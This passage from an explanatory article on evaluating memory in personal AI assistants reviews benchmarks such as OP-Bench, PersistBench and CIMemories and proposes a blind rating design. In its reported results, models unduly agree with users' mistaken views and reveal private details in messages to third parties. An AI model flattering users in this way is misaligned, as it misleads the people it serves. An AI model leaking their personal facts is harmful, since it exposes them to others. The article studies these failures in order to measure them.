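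Gulaya, the paper's only author, developed BaseLayer, the software that writes the specifications, and so has an interest in the result. The code is public, so others can repeat the work. An autobiography is also unusually good material, because its author has already arranged a life into a consistent story. Forty chats about recipes and flights would contain far less about how Maya reasons. An assistant can also predict a user's behavior correctly and still reply unsuitably. If it predicts that Maya will put off seeing a doctor, it shouldn't help her delay.

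### When memory makes the reply worse

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, test for three kinds of excess: bringing up personal facts that have nothing to do with the question, agreeing with the user when the user is wrong, and giving nearly the same personalised reply to different questions. They wrote 1,700 items about 20 people from LoCoMo's conversations. Adding a memory system lowered the score by between 26.2% and 61.1%, depending on the model and the system. With GPT-4o mini as the reader, the two tests ranked the systems very differently:

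| Memory | LoCoMo recall | OP-Bench (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 83.1 |
| Simple search | 48.7% | 56.0 |
| Mem0 | 6.1% | 46.3 |
| MemU | 56.8% | 40.5 |
| MemOS | 77.9% | 41.9 |

MemOS recalled by far the most but came second to last on restraint. (Mem0's 6.1% is so far below its other published LoCoMo scores that something probably went wrong in the set-up.) Poor restraint came partly from the search. The memory systems returned records even when a question had no connection with the user's past, and the models gave those records more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Recall@k can't measure this fault because it is undefined for questions with no evidence.

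It is no surprise that the version without memory won, since it has no personal facts to overuse. A score on OP-Bench means little without a test of useful memory beside it. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, include both. They put a short list of memories in the prompt and gave 18 models 200 requests where memories from another part of life should not affect the reply, 200 where the user's views should not sway a factual answer, and 100 where the reply does need a memory. These are some of the failure rates:

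| Model | Used unrelated memories | Agreed unduly | Failed to use a needed memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 53.0% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These failure rates don't measure how often assistants misbehave in ordinary use, because a program repeatedly altered the memories and requests to provoke failures and kept the most successful versions. In the first two columns, a model fails an item if any of three replies is bad, so if each reply had an independent 22% chance of being bad, the failure rate would be 53%.

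Models that used needed memories more reliably tended to misuse unrelated ones slightly more, but the correlation between the two failure rates was weak (−0.38), and with only 18 models it could easily be zero. A good recall score is therefore almost no help in predicting whether a model will misuse unrelated memories. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried passing on only memories with at least 60% similarity to the request. Misuse of unrelated memories fell from 50% to 0%, but failures to use a needed memory rose from 20% to 97%.

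One failure type they describe is "thematic bridging", in which a broad idea links two unrelated parts of the user's life. PersonaMem's step from yoga schedules to bento deliveries looks much like this. A reply could plausibly pass one test and fail the other, so the tests apply different standards of good personalisation, and an evaluator has to decide which standard suits the product.

### Disclosure in the wrong setting

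A remembered fact can do more harm when the reply goes to somebody else. If Maya asks for a letter to a landlord, it may need to mention her income but shouldn't mention her weight. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tests this with ten invented people, each with about 147 personal details and 45 writing tasks. It reports the share of details that a model ever reveals where it shouldn't, and the share of necessary details that it includes. The second measure is needed because a model that revealed nothing would score perfectly on the first.

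When it wrote five drafts of every message, GPT-5 wrongly revealed 25.1% of the details at least once and included 56.6% of the necessary ones. GPT-4o revealed less (14.8%) but also included less (44.0%), and Qwen-3 32B revealed 69.1%. Even a detail with a 1% chance of wrongly appearing in any one letter has a 33% chance ($1-0.99^{40}$) of appearing in at least one of forty. With a single draft per task, the share of details GPT-5 wrongly revealed rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after forty. The 9.6% figure is closer to ordinary use than 25.1%, since people don't usually send five versions of a letter.

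GPT-5 also supplied the labels for what is appropriate, although the researchers kept only the cases where it gave the same verdict from three different attitudes to privacy. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) does not use the set for its main experiments, partly because many labels are missing from the released version. Training does seem to reduce the problem. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model revealed about 26% of the details after 48 tasks, but stayed below 5% after the researchers trained it to judge each setting. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the question from facts to preferences. For example, Maya may enjoy jokes and emoji in her own chats, but a letter to her landlord should have neither.

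### Whether an assistant improves with use

All these tests score a reply at one moment. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton, tests whether a personal assistant gets better at serving someone as experience builds up. It has 204 short tasks grouped into 26 scenarios. An early task might teach the assistant a preference, a procedure or a correction that a later task, in a fresh session, requires but does not repeat. The researchers run each later task with and without access to what the assistant saved and take the difference, because better results on later tasks could simply mean that those tasks are easier.

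Saved experience helped all seven models tested in the assistant software Hermes. The average gain ranged from 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to the full results in a Chinese news report, Sina's *AI助手真的会"越用越懂你"吗？* (2026). The gains were usually large for remembered facts and updates, and smaller for multi-step procedures (0.03 to 0.19). When different programs ran the same model, one of them, Agent-Zero, did slightly worse with its saved experience than without it.

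Xue and colleagues also check the logs for signs that the assistant saved, found and used the right information. Hermes and another program, nanobot, both gained 0.13, but the evidence that the gain came from this process was stronger for Hermes (0.64 against 0.57). The test is good evidence that an assistant can learn a user's rules. But a grading program decides whether each task succeeded, so the results don't show whether a user would notice or value the improvement.

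### Own memory, no memory, another user's memory

The most direct way to find out whether replies suit Maya is to ask her. For each of her real requests, the evaluator generates three replies with the same model and instructions. One uses her own memory, one uses none, and one uses the memory of another user. Maya rates them in random order without being told which is which. The average ratings $\bar r$ then split the benefit of memory into two parts:

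$$\bar r_{\text{own}} - \bar r_{\text{none}} = (\bar r_{\text{own}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}) + (\bar r_{\text{other}} - \bar r_{\text{none}}).$$

The first part depends on the memory being hers. The second is the effect of having anybody's memory, which may make replies longer, warmer or more specific, or may fill them with mistakes. Here are invented ratings from 1 to 7 for two systems:

| Memory used | System A | System B |
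|---|---|---|
| Maya's own | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Another user's | 4.4 | 5.5 |

Both systems gain 0.6 from memory. For system B, another person's memory gives almost the same gain, so its replies are hardly personal. Comparing only the first two rows would not have shown this. Pulipaka and colleagues used a similar swap in PersistBench, with an LLM judge instead of users. Swapping memories between items cut failures by a factor of 2 to 12, which confirmed that the particular memories had caused most of the failures.

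The test is stricter if the other user is similar to Maya in age, city and occupation, because the system then has to do better than a good guess about people like her. If the second memory belongs to a retired farmer with three dogs, Maya will easily spot it, and system A's low rating may only show that people dislike obvious mistakes. The other users must consent to the use of their memories, unless the memories are invented. Maya's allergy should stay in all three versions.

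The test needs about $(2.8 \times 1.5/0.3)^2 = 196$ users, each rating one request, to detect an average difference of 0.3 points with 80% probability, if the difference between two ratings has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Having each user rate several requests would reduce that number somewhat. Some requests should be ones where memory is useless, such as converting cups to grams, because a good system should score the same on them with all three memories.

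In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot for five days. The chatbot either remembered earlier sessions, had a profile from a survey, or had neither. People rated the first two versions as more personalised, by 0.67 to 0.79 standard deviations, but not as more competent or more appropriate in their replies. Ratings of usefulness did not rise any faster with these versions either. This fits the diary trial in *MemUse*, where more memory didn't raise satisfaction. However, the five days of advice on set topics in *Tailored to you* gave memory limited scope to help.

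Ratings of usefulness and competence rose from day to day in all three groups. If Maya used the version without memory one week and the version with memory the next, the second could look better only because she had got used to the assistant. Rating the replies side by side avoids this. The instructions can also distort the result. After the first session, before the chatbot with memory had anything to recall, its users were already less inclined than the control group to take its advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its instructions to personalise may explain this, so all three versions need identical instructions.

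Blinding will be imperfect, because a reply that mentions Porto reveals which memory it used. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 71% of 530 participants felt they could tell the different models apart, though they may have been wrong. The evaluator can ask Maya to guess which memory each reply used and check whether the results hold where she guessed wrong.

Maya's rating can be misleading even if it is honest and blind. She may prefer a reply because it agrees with her, and PersistBench found undue agreement in nearly every model. She also can't mark a reply down for faults she doesn't notice, such as leaving out a better restaurant or including a private detail in the fourth paragraph of a letter she skimmed. In the DeepMind trial, people whose chatbot had memory did not report revealing more about themselves, but a count of their messages suggested that their disclosures grew faster than the control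 group's. The evaluator should therefore have someone else check the same replies for factual errors, unsafe suggestions and misplaced disclosures, and ask Maya a few days later whether she cooked the meal and would want it again.
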